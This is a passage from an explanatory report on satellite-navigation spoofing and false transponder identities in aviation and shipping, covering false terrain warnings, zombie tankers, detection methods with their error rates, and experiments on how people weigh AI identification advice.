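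Obeying a false warning can be dangerous. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), published by the trade association for air traffic control providers, describes two aircraft that received false warnings while approaching airports in 2024. One climbed to 6,500 feet at 4,700 feet a minute and the other to 8,000 feet at 4,600 feet a minute, both without clearance. The published procedure for an abandoned landing at each airport was to climb only to 2,000 feet. The aircraft also overshot the altitudes their crews had selected, by 500 and 900 feet, but neither met other traffic.

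In June 2024, an aircraft at 37,000 feet climbed after a false warning while another approached from the opposite direction at 38,000 feet. The controllers' software detected the change in altitude, and a controller told the crew about the other aircraft. The crew levelled off at 37,400 feet, only 600 feet below the other aircraft instead of the required 1,000, and then descended.

TCAS might not have helped in time, because terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings. This makes sense when the terrain warning is correct, since an aircraft about to hit a mountain cannot safely obey an order to descend. But a false terrain warning can suppress a correct warning about another aircraft. A false TCAS order interferes less with the other safeguards, because TCAS continues to monitor other traffic and a terrain warning can still override the order.

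### How many flights it affects

IATA counted 57.1 losses of satellite signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as airlines submit more data. One flight can account for several losses. The figures cover lost signals, which result mainly from jamming, and give little indication of how many crews received a false position or an order to climb. IATA has proposed an analysis of terrain warnings linked to interference.

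CANSO gives a more detailed count for one unnamed block of airspace next to a conflict zone in 2024:

| Controllers' reports in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| All reports of jamming or spoofing | 2,653 |
| Classified as spoofing | 799 |
| Aircraft that needed directions from a controller | 513 |
| Terrain warnings | 32 |
| Problems with TCAS | 24 |
| Climbs without clearance | 9 |
| Climbs that broke the minimum separation | 1 |

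Terrain warnings appeared in about 1.2 percent of the reports. CANSO says the true totals are probably higher because reporting was inconsistent. If all nine climbs followed warnings among the 32 reported, crews obeyed at least 28 percent of those warnings. The share for all warnings, including unreported ones, could be much lower, because crews have more reason to report a warning if they climbed than if they ignored it.

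The problem continued after 2024. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* reports that a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv lost both satellite receivers in July 2025 and received a "Pull Up" warning.

### What the FAA and EASA tell crews

The usual rule for a terrain warning is to climb at once. European operating rules make the captain responsible for immediate corrective action when the warning system detects that the aircraft is too close to the ground. Standard Boeing and Airbus procedures let the crew treat the warning as a caution in daylight if they can clearly see that no terrain or obstacle is in the way. Neither regulator has given crews general permission to ignore terrain warnings wherever spoofing occurs.

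The current European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (3 July 2026), recommends, but does not require, that crews check their position and time against sources other than satellites, and follow the manufacturer's instructions for their type of aircraft when they suspect spoofing. It has no rule of its own on when to disregard or switch off a terrain warning.

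EASA added a radio call for crews that climb because of a warning they attribute to interference. The pilot says "GNSS pull up" (GNSS stands for global navigation satellite system) and gives the aircraft's altitude, so the controller can warn everyone nearby. The call makes obeying a false warning less dangerous, though it does not help the crew decide whether the warning is true. Three months earlier, CANSO had complained that no standard wording existed for emergency climbs.

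The FAA also relies on manufacturers. Its January 2024 safety alert, *Recognizing and Mitigating Global Positioning System (GPS) / Global Navigation Satellite System* (2024), recommends actions for operators. According to a summary by NBAA (2024), the American business aviation association, crews should review the manufacturer's guidance for their aircraft and equipment. Ryan's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* describes the guide that the FAA updated in March 2026. The guide lists false terrain warnings among the signs of interference and tells pilots to compare satellite data with independent sources, including after they leave the affected area.

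Clausnitzer (2024) says in the FAA presentation *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* that a pilot who gets repeated false warnings must either ignore them or carry out the required checklists and evasive manoeuvres. The pilot cannot mute the spoken warnings or turn them down.

Some crews can switch off the look-ahead function, which leaves the older radio-altimeter warnings working. OPSGROUP's GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) recommends this only at cruising altitude and only if the procedure is approved. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* (2026), an instruction for one of its cockpit systems, lets pilots inhibit nuisance terrain alerts when they suspect spoofing, but airline crews cannot assume it applies to their equipment. A crew might also forget to switch the function back on before descending, or might switch it back on while the system's position is still wrong.

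### When obeying a doubtful warning is safer

Whether a crew should obey depends on how likely the warning is to be true and on how dangerous each mistake would be. Let *q* be the chance that the warning is true, *c* the chance that obeying a false warning causes a fatal accident, and *t* the chance that ignoring a true one does. If the accidents are equally bad, obeying is safer when:

*q* × *t* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

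Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a true warning is fatal half the time, and that one unnecessary climb in 10,000 causes a collision. Obeying is then safer if more than about one warning in 5,000 is true. Even if one unnecessary climb in 100 caused a collision, obeying would still be safer if more than one in 51 was true. CANSO's nine climbs caused no collisions, but nine cases are too few to estimate a small risk.

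A crew flying low in cloud should usually climb when it gets a terrain warning, even if it thinks the warning is probably false. At 37,000 feet, the chance of hitting terrain is zero, so obeying the warning only adds risk. A rule that requires the same response in both situations will be wrong in one of them.

| Warning | Cost of obeying if it is false | Cost of ignoring it if it is true | Safer response |
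|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS order | Usually a small change of height or an abandoned landing | Collision with another aircraft | Obey, within the existing exceptions |
| Terrain, at 37,000 feet | A fast climb towards other traffic, with traffic warnings suppressed | None, because no terrain is that high | Stay level, under an approved procedure |
| Terrain, low down in daylight, with the ground clearly in sight | An abandoned landing and a possible conflict with traffic above | A crash, if the crew has misjudged what it sees | Treat as a caution only if the path is visibly clear |
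| Terrain, low down at night or in cloud | The same | A crash into the ground | Climb and tell the controller |

The calculation treats each warning separately, but false warnings also affect how crews respond later. CANSO warns that pilots may ignore a real terrain warning after many false ones. According to RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), the FAA guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and slow or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects on pilots. Disregarding a system can be reasonable where most of its warnings are false, but it would be algorithm aversion if crews carried their distrust into places where the system was reliable.

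An accident that did not involve spoofing shows how dangerous it can be to distrust a terrain warning. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was flying in cloud towards Mount Salak. TAWS correctly warned the crew of terrain, but the captain assumed that its terrain database was faulty and switched the warning off. The aircraft hit the mountain, killing all 45 people on board. Indonesian investigators concluded from simulations that the crew could have avoided the crash by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning. The captain had no independent evidence that the alarm was false, only a plausible explanation for why it might be, and frequent spoofing gives every crew such an explanation.

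### Checks that fit into the time available

Crews must do most of their checking before the warning, because half a minute is too short to diagnose a navigation system and also climb. A clock that jumps, a map that shifts, or an unexplained difference between airspeed and ground speed suggests that the satellite data is wrong. Crews can also compare the displayed position with radio beacons on the ground and with the inertial system, which calculates position from the aircraft's own movements. Some aircraft combine inertial and satellite data, however, so their inertial system is not a fully independent check.

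Once the warning sounds, the quickest check is the pressure altimeter, which does not use satellites. If the aircraft is higher than any terrain in the region, the crew can reject the warning without knowing the aircraft's exact position. At lower altitudes, the crew has to compare the aircraft's altitude with the minimum safe altitude on the chart, which requires a reliable position. *Recognising, mitigating and adapting to GNSS interference (jamming or spoofing)*, from Australia's regulator, CASA, advises pilots who are below the minimum safe altitude during interference to climb above terrain.

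The radio altimeter is also independent of satellites, but it only measures height above the ground directly below. A low or rapidly falling reading supports the warning, but a high one does not disprove it, because there may be a steep mountain ahead. Looking outside is quick and reliable in clear daylight. CANSO reports good visibility for at least one of the two approaches on which crews climbed in 2024. The crew on that approach might have been able to use the daylight exception if they were flying by day.

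A crew has fewer ways to check a TCAS order. They may see the other aircraft, but failing to see it is weak evidence that it isn't there. The controller's radar may also miss an aircraft without a working transponder, and asking the controller takes time the crew needs for the manoeuvre. It is safer to obey the order and ask afterwards. If several crews report phantom traffic at the same place, as happened near Washington, controllers can warn later crews. That warning would justify more caution about the alerts, but not ignoring an order.

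Controllers can help much more with a suspect position if they have time, but their own equipment may depend on satellites. In August 2024, in an airspace that CANSO does not name, aircraft on a radar screen jumped back to earlier positions for about five seconds, and two disappeared. Three of the five radars took their time from satellite receivers affected by interference. Engineers disconnected those receivers and switched to the radars' internal clocks, set from another time source. A crew asking for its position during those five seconds could have received a wrong answer from a source that seemed independent.

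Controllers also have to understand what the crew has lost. On 25 December 2024, the pilots of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 told the controller at Grozny in Russia that both satellite receivers had failed. CANSO also reports a false terrain warning. The pilots asked for directions to an approach that used a ground beacon. After one failed attempt to land, the controller told them to expect a satellite approach, even though they had just repeated that they could not fly one. A missile hit the aircraft as it was leaving the area. The aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. CANSO does not say why the missile was fired, so its account does not establish whether the false satellite signals were a factor.

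## False identities broadcast by ships and aircraft, and how well software detects them

The false satellite signals that set off terrain warnings in airliners deceive the crew on board. At sea, forgers can also deceive people far from the ship, such as sanctions officials, insurers and naval staffs who follow traffic on a screen. These people often have hours to examine a suspicious signal, whereas a pilot or a missile crew has seconds. How useful the extra time is depends on whether they can find evidence the forger does not control.

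### Warships that never left port

On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen leaving Odessa and sailing to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea. Both ships were still docked in Odessa, in view of witnesses and a live webcam. On 23 June, Defender did sail past Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside waters that Russia claims. Russian forces said they fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* argues that if Defender had not been broadcasting AIS, a forged track could have made the situation worse by showing the ship closer to shore or making threatening manoeuvres.

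Global Fishing Watch, which analyses ship-tracking data, had found similar forgeries earlier that year. False tracks showed nine Swedish naval vessels on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February, and the Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked normal on a map, but AIS messages contain much more than a name and a position, and the analyst Bjorn Bergman found a pattern in them that distinguished the false tracks from real broadcasts. He then searched a global database and found the same pattern in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly European and American, between August 2020 and July 2021.

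Bergman checked the suspicious tracks against satellite images, including radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1, which can be taken through cloud and reliably show ships longer than 50 metres. For 15 vessels from seven countries, the images showed no ship at the position given by the suspicious track. When the same vessels' tracks were normal, the images showed a ship in the right place. One radar image clearly showed two fishing trawlers, 27 and 35 metres long, but not the 100-metre American survey ship that AIS had placed nearby.

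The software did well on every track that Bergman could check, but those checks do not give a detection rate because the search could find only tracks that shared the Swedish pattern. A forger using a different program might have left a different pattern or none.

It is also unclear how the false positions got into the data. Public tracking sites collect reports from contributors' shore receivers, and somebody had previously fed simulated yacht races into these sites. The false warship positions reached the database only through shore stations, not satellites. A station in Gdynia, Poland, supposedly received one from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, although a shore antenna usually reaches no more than about 60 miles. If the forger inserted the positions into the data feed without transmitting anything, ships in the area received no false signal, and only people who relied on the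 feed could be misled.

Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, saw little military danger in faked warship positions. He said in the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier* that warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. But Defender was using it off Crimea, probably to show that its passage was innocent. Bergman said that researchers did not know who had faked the positions.

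### Ships that use a scrapped ship's number

A merchant ship broadcasts two identification numbers. The country whose flag it flies assigns its Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), which someone on board can change by hand. Its International Maritime Organization (IMO) number identifies the vessel itself. Port inspectors, insurers and sanctions-screening systems mainly use the IMO number, according to The National (2026). An operator who wants to avoid sanctions can therefore broadcast the IMO number of a ship that no longer exists. People in the trade call a ship that does this a zombie vessel.

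Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, tracked the tanker Macho Queen as it took on a false identity. Shortly before an American sanctions listing, the tanker loaded about two million barrels of Iranian crude oil from another ship off Malaysia. It stopped broadcasting its IMO number on 22 August. On 26 September it reappeared as Lavin, broadcasting the IMO number of a tanker scrapped in 2018 and an MMSI from Mali, which has no coast. In January 2026 a tanker under American sanctions passed through the English Channel using the number of a scrapped or deregistered ship, according to RUSI's *Russian ‘zombie’ tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026).

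On 20 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a ship left the Strait of Hormuz broadcasting the identity of the gas carrier Jamal. Bloomberg's *Zombie Ship Posing as LNG Carrier Appears to Transit Hormuz* (2026) reported that the real Jamal had been beached at an Indian demolition yard since October. Windward, which sells ship-tracking software, found the Jamal's identification number listed as "broken up" in Equasis, a database of merchant ships. An analyst told The National that such identities work because nobody compares the physical ship with its digital record in real time. If a screening program finds no sanctions against the number, it clears the ship without alerting anyone, so the software's decision stands by default without human review.

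Some sanctioned ships keep their own names and falsify their positions instead. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a study of worldwide AIS traffic, describes the tanker Hyperion, which appeared to be inland near Vladivostok while it was carrying Russian oil to China. Other ships on the same route showed no disturbance, so the tanker itself probably sent the false position. Over about ten weeks, the study identified between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably done the same, depending on how strictly it defined an anomaly. Switching AIS off would have been riskier for them, because insurers and ports treat long silences as a warning sign.

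### False positions around the Strait of Hormuz

Most of the disruption reported around Hormuz involved ships whose crews were not trying to deceive anyone. Between 15 and 18 June 2025, Windward counted an average of 972 ships a day affected by satellite-navigation interference, which made some appear to be on land in Iran. The company calls this jamming, but false positions usually indicate spoofing.

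*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* found persistent false positions at Hormuz in data from late 2024 and early 2025, well before the war of 2026. In March 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center, or JMIC (2026), which advises merchant ships, reported more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours. That figure counts events across a wide area, not ships in the strait. About 138 ships normally pass through the strait each day, but on one day that month JMIC could confirm only four. A specialist told Lloyd's List that Iran was probably trying to stop ships using the strait, while neighbouring countries had switched on their anti-drone defences. Much of the interference may therefore not have been aimed at shipping.

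Many ships then stopped broadcasting. Windward's *Maritime Visibility Collapses as Tensions Escalate Around Hormuz* reports that satellite radar detected 167 commercial-size vessels near Hormuz on 5 May 2026, 146 of them without an AIS signal. A system that relied on AIS alone would have shown only 21. A missing signal was poor evidence of smuggling there, because any crew that feared an attack had a reason to switch off its transponder.

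A false position can also look like a false identity. In March 2026, several tracking services placed the tanker Omega Trader in Mumbai, although other evidence suggested it might have come through Hormuz. The reported location was not an oil-import terminal, and the reported speed was implausibly high for such a large tanker. Either a false satellite position or another ship using the tanker's name could explain the signals. Oil & Gas 360's *Iraqi crude tanker signals questioned as Hormuz transit remains unclear* did not establish which explanation was correct.

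### Five ways to check a broadcast

The simplest check is whether a ship could have moved as reported. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* flags a report that implies a speed above 60 knots, places the ship on land, or puts it more than 5 km from the position predicted from its previous movement. To avoid reacting to brief glitches, the software requires at least 70 percent of a ship's reports in a 30-minute window to be abnormal. It then checks whether other ships show the same disturbance. If the reported positions of many ships of different types and flags jump together, someone is probably transmitting false satellite signals. If only one ship's position jumps, its transponder may be faulty, its crew may be lying, or two distant ships may be using the same identification number (MMSI).

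Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *SeaSpoofFinder*, also require several ships to make similar jumps. This removes many false alarms, although data gaps and sudden jumps back to port can still look like spoofing in busy waters. They caution that AIS data alone cannot show who was responsible.

Next, software can look up the ship's numbers in a registry. This exposed the ship calling itself Jamal, and the Mali number made Lavin look suspicious. But the check works best against carelessly chosen identities. If a ship broadcasts the number of a similar vessel that is still in service, the registry shows nothing wrong.

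A third check uses the radio signal's direction or its time of arrival. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes multilateration, in which several ground receivers compare when the same aircraft's signal reached them. Suppose an aircraft claims to be 30 km from receiver A and 90 km from receiver B. Radio waves travel 0.3 km in a microsecond, so the signal should reach B later by:

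(90 − 30) ÷ 0.3 = 200 microseconds

Software can check the position a ship or aircraft reports by comparing when its signal arrives at different receivers. If the signal reaches two receivers at the same moment, the transmitter must be equally far from both, so a reported position nearer to one of them is false. Each pair of receivers limits the transmitter to a curve, and additional receivers narrow this down to a point. The receivers' clocks have to agree closely, because an error of one microsecond shifts the distance difference by 300 metres. Spoofed satellite signals can also upset clocks that take their time from satellites. The method is hard to use at sea, where few places have enough receivers within range.

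Satellite radar and photographs show whether a ship is at its reported position and roughly how large it is, but they seldom show its name.

The last check, radio fingerprinting, uses small imperfections in a transmitter's electronics that slightly distort every signal it sends. These distortions stay the same when a crew types in a new name. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* tested whether its software recognized transmitters by their hardware rather than by, for example, each ship's usual route. The paper trained one version only on the end of each message, which contains no name, position or course. This version still rated a false claim as more suspicious than a true one in 99.5 percent of comparisons.

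| Check | Is it independent of the forged message? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and place | No | An invented track that looks plausible |
| Registry | Partly, since the registry is independent but the number comes from the message | The borrowed number of a ship still in service |
| Direction and arrival time | Yes | A false name sent from the true position |
| Satellite radar and imagery | Yes | A false name on a real ship of similar size |
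| Radio fingerprint | Yes, once the receiver has learned which transmitter belongs to which ship | A false satellite position sent by the rightful transmitter |

Radio fingerprints and arrival times also require a radio signal. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026) notes that fingerprinting cannot identify aircraft that stay silent. For the same reason, it would not have helped with the 146 silent ships near Hormuz. It would not have identified the false warships either if their positions existed only in a database, although a receiver near the supposed track could have reported no signal.

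### How the detectors performed

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* used signals from real ships in the Istanbul Strait, recorded by one receiver over 13 days in September 2026. The software first stored examples of each known ship's signals, a step called enrolment. It then compared every new message with those examples and kept a running score of the evidence against the sender:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln(0.095 ÷ *p*))

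Here *p* is the share of genuine messages that look even less typical than the new one. An ordinary message with *p* at 0.5 lowers the score by about 1.7, while an odd one with *p* at 0.01 raises it by about 2.3. If the alarm level is about 37, roughly 17 such odd messages in a row trigger an alert. The software can therefore act on many small discrepancies that wouldn't be convincing alone.

The signals changed enough in ten days that the original alarm threshold wrongly flagged 20.9 percent of genuine 50-message sequences. After the researchers reset the threshold using the first few hours of new traffic from known ships, false alarms fell to 5.3 percent, and the software detected 88.8 percent of sequences from unknown transmitters. Those transmitters belonged to ordinary ships that the researchers had not enrolled, not to real forgers.

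To simulate false claims by known ships, the researchers relabelled genuine recordings with another ship's MMSI. The software detected 98.4 percent of these sequences, with a false alarm rate of 4.9 percent. This result comes from the same receiver, and another antenna or stretch of water might change the signals in ways the software has not been exposed to.

Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, tested a harder kind of false position by adding simulated gradual changes in altitude, speed or heading to genuine ADS-B flight records. In the altitude attack, the error grew by 82 feet with each record. With records 10 seconds apart, this looks like an aircraft climbing at an ordinary rate of about 500 feet a minute. After about two minutes, however, the error exceeds the 1,000 feet that normally separate aircraft vertically.

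The best model detected about 99 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 percent of genuine traffic. In a test with an attack absent from the training data, in which an aircraft appeared to stop in mid-air, overall accuracy fell from about 99 to 91 percent and false alarms rose to 3.6 percent. This drop is concerning because an airliner that stops in mid-air should be easier to spot than one that drifts slightly off course.

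*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* studied real interference, so the researchers had no definitive record of which positions were false. The software found 31 areas with persistent anomalies, and the researchers found strong evidence of spoofing in 22 of them. Outside reports supported 13 of the 22. The study could not measure what share of all spoofing it caught, and its rules exclude short episodes, small shifts and anything that affects a single ship.

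| Study | Forgery | Detection rate | False alarms | New conditions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* | Unenrolled ships | 88.8 percent | 5.3 percent of 50-message sequences | Later days, but the same receiver |
| The same | Simulated false claims by enrolled ships | 98.4 percent | 4.9 percent of 50-message sequences | Later days, but the same receiver |
| Ngamboé and colleagues | Simulated gradual drift | About 99 percent | 1.2 percent of genuine traffic | Different days and one new attack, but the same receiver network |
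| *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* | Real satellite spoofing | Unknown | Under 0.1 percent of ships in the median of 22 ports with no reported spoofing | Two further AIS feeds, from the US and Denmark |

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable because false alarms are counted per few minutes of signals in the fingerprinting study, but per ship, over its whole record, in the worldwide AIS study. The simulated attackers also did not try to defeat the detector.

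*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* tested one kind of deliberate deception, in which an unknown ship claimed to be the enrolled ship whose signals its own most resembled. The test that compares a signal with the claimed ship detected only 58 percent of these sequences. This is a worst case, because the attacker would need the detector's own model and data to choose the best identity. The separate test for unknown transmitters ignores the claimed name, so it should still catch most of these ships. A station could run both tests, but its false-alarm rate would then be between 5.3 and 10.2 percent, and the study did not measure the combination. It also did not test an attacker who imitates another transmitter's distortions, which other researchers have shown to be possible.

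### From an error rate to alerts per day

Suppose a shore station monitors a strait that 138 ships pass through each day, the normal traffic at Hormuz, and has enrolled all of them. Suppose also that each ship stays in range for an hour and that 50 messages take five minutes, so the software judges each ship 12 times:

138 ships × 12 judgements × 5.3 percent ≈ 88 false alerts a day

The station would get a false alert about every 16 minutes. If one ship a day used a false identity and the software flagged 88.8 percent of its sequences, that ship would add about 11 alerts. Only about one alert in nine would be real, because genuine threats are rare. Most of the missile warnings in the Patriot example were false for the same reason.

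| Alarm setting | Sequences from unknown ships detected | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| The original level, ten days later | Not reported | 346 |
| 5.3 percent false alarms | 88.8 percent | 88 |
| 2 percent | 74.0 percent | 33 |
| 1 percent | 63.7 percent | 17 |

The last two rows are best cases, because the researchers chose those alarm levels after seeing the test data. Still, a stricter setting would miss fewer ships than the table suggests. The software gets 12 chances to check a ship that stays in range for an hour, so it can miss several sequences and still catch the ship. The extra chances help less with ships whose signals closely resemble an enrolled ship's, since the software tends to miss those repeatedly. False alerts tend to come from the same few ships, so a station could group them and have an officer check each ship once.

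A real station could not enrol every ship in advance, so the software would often flag an honest first-time visitor as an unknown transmitter. The flag would be correct, but it wouldn't mean that the ship is lying, so the sensible label is "unverified".

Aircraft produce far more data. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) uses about 607 million ADS-B reports collected over three months in Northeast Asia, or roughly 6.7 million a day. If software divided them into sequences of 50, the length that Ngamboé and colleagues used, and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent, it would raise about 1,600 false alerts a day, more than one a minute. This is only a rough illustration, because they tested their model on records spaced 10 seconds apart, not raw reports. Still, a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent can produce far too many alerts for people to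 check each one.

### What people do with an alert

Air traffic controllers have very little time to judge whether a signal is false. The model that Ngamboé and colleagues preferred takes 7.26 seconds to produce a result. They consider this acceptable in quiet airspace because a rotating radar updates an aircraft's position only every 5 to 12 seconds. A faster model takes 2.1 seconds but makes more mistakes. Neither figure includes the time an attack must run before the software has enough altered records to detect it. Controllers near an airport may be able to look out of the window for the aircraft. En route controllers depend entirely on their sensors, so a quick comparison with radar is more useful to them than a longer analysis of the ADS-B messages.

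Analysts who track ships can spend days or months on a case, as Bergman did with the warships. He used photographs of port visits to confirm which MMSI belonged to which warship, and searched for satellite images taken at the right time. In one of its own cases, Windward combined several weak signs, including a visit to a scrapyard, changes of flag and MMSI, long silences and links to Iran. The company says each could have an innocent explanation but together they indicated deliberate concealment. This is reasonable if the signs are independent, but changes of MMSI, silences and implausible positions all come from the same AIS record, and a faulty or shared transponder could cause more than one of them.

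Coastguard officers within reach of a ship can call it by radio, compare its reported position with coastal radar, point a camera at it or send a patrol boat to read the name on its hull. A radio call proves little, because a crew that broadcasts a false name can also give the same name by voice. A photograph or an inspection gives the officers evidence that the software did not have.

Having hours to review a case strengthens the argument for deferring to people, mainly because they can use the time to get evidence from another source. Unlike the Patriot crews, a person investigating a ship can usually wait for that evidence, and a ship whose offence is carrying sanctioned oil will not destroy anything in the meantime. Wrongly detaining it could cost its owner a great deal, so there is little reason to let software decide alone. The argument is much weaker if the reviewer only looks at the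 same AIS track again. The forged warship tracks looked normal on a map, so a reviewer with no outside evidence might have accepted them, whereas a program easily found the pattern across a global database.

Checking a ship's broadcast position against a satellite image can take more than a day. Sentinel-1 images any given place in Europe only about every two days, and a tanker moving at 12 knots covers 576 nautical miles in that time. By the time an image shows that the tanker broadcast a false position, it may have already delivered its cargo. Commercial satellites can sometimes provide an image sooner, but someone has to decide which ships are worth the expense.

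If an officer needed 15 minutes to review each of the 88 daily alerts in the example, the work would take 22 hours, or nearly three shifts. An overloaded officer might start dismissing alerts without checking them, and the station would then be relying on someone who was not really making a judgement. The station could set the software to raise fewer alerts, or have it sort them and request radar comparisons automatically, leaving the officer to judge the remaining cases.

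People also have to keep forged signals out of the data used to calibrate the software. The fingerprinting system resets its alarm level using traffic assumed to be genuine. If a forger is already transmitting under a known ship's name during the reset, the system treats the forged signals as normal and becomes less likely to catch them later. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* suggests using ships whose identity someone has confirmed by sight or through a port authority. People can do this in advance, and it improves later decisions, including those that leave no time for a person to check.

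## Experiments on people who use identification aids

Accident reports rarely record how often a crew accepted or rejected the same equipment's advice on other days. In an experiment, researchers know what every object is and choose when the aid will be wrong, so they can count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. Experiments are less realistic, though, because participants kill nobody if they shoot the wrong figure on a screen and are in no danger if they hesitate.

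### Friend or enemy, with advice that was wrong half the time

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at still pictures of aircraft and decided whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The correct answer depended on the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail.

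After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft. The first five of these ten were easier because enough of each aircraft was visible to work out the answer. In the harder five, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, the participant usually received advice and could then keep that answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained. They randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

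People switched their answers a little more often when the aircraft was harder to identify, and when the survey said the adviser had been through extensive testing. They switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still being tested. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

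Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people knew about AI. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people at each level would switch after AI advice. The estimates were 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

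The curve alone is weak evidence of automation bias because it combines switches to right and wrong answers. A group that switches 25 percent of the time may be making better use of the advice than one that switches 16 percent of the time. The share of switches that led to the right answer is more informative. Among people who had done badly in practice, it rose from about half to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

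It is also hard to say how much trust in the advice would have been reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser described as well tested. The advice was right only half the time, so it deserved no trust, but participants could not discover this because the feedback stopped after practice.

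### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured accuracy only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

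| Result | Public | Cadets | Trials counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0 percent | 3.9 percent | All easier trials with AI advice |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the people | 18.2 percent | 8.3 percent | Only those in which the advice was wrong |
| Did not switch to follow right advice | 45.1 percent | 44.4 percent | All easier trials with AI advice |

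The first row understates how often people followed wrong advice. Its rates are based on 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, about as many as one would expect if the totals include every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice was right and nobody could have been misled by it. The adjusted figures divide by only the trials with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both rates.

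Even the adjusted rates include trials in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the wrong advice, so the participant could not switch to it. The cadets probably had fewer of these trials, since they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They therefore probably had more chances to abandon a correct answer because of wrong advice, yet they did so less often.

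The third row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret because it probably includes many trials in which the person's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. If half the advice was right, the public failed to switch in about 90 percent of the right-advice trials and the cadets in about 89 percent. People are unlikely to have rejected good advice that often.

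Nearly equal percentages in the table are therefore compatible with a large difference between the cadets and the public. Suppose that 75 percent of the cadets' first answers were correct and 60 percent of the public's. The cadets would then have rejected correct advice in about 55 percent of the trials in which it contradicted them, and the public in about 75 percent. So the table does not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that training had not made the cadets more willing to accept correct advice, or their conclusion that people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

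The evidence is stronger that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, though cadets made only 20 such mistakes. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates, 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, do not overlap. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI and trust in AI.

It is less clear that military training made the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets took it three years later, and 45 percent of those invited volunteered. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly tended to agree. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

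The results also don't show how experienced operators would behave with equipment they use every day. The cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the points in a course for taking part. The AI they used was wrong half the time, whereas a fielded classifier may be right for months before it fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If that finding holds, the Patriot crews of 2003, whom the Army had taught to trust their system, may have been easier to mislead than the cadets.

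The experiment covered only the error of accepting wrong advice. Participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer, so the experiment could not measure how often people miss a threat because the software gives no warning.

### What people make of an "unknown" reading

In the aircraft experiments, the adviser always gave the answer "friendly" or "enemy". Users of a real IFF system must also decide what a missing reply means. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian defence research, describes experiments on this problem with a simulated aid for foot soldiers. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the queried figure remains "unknown".

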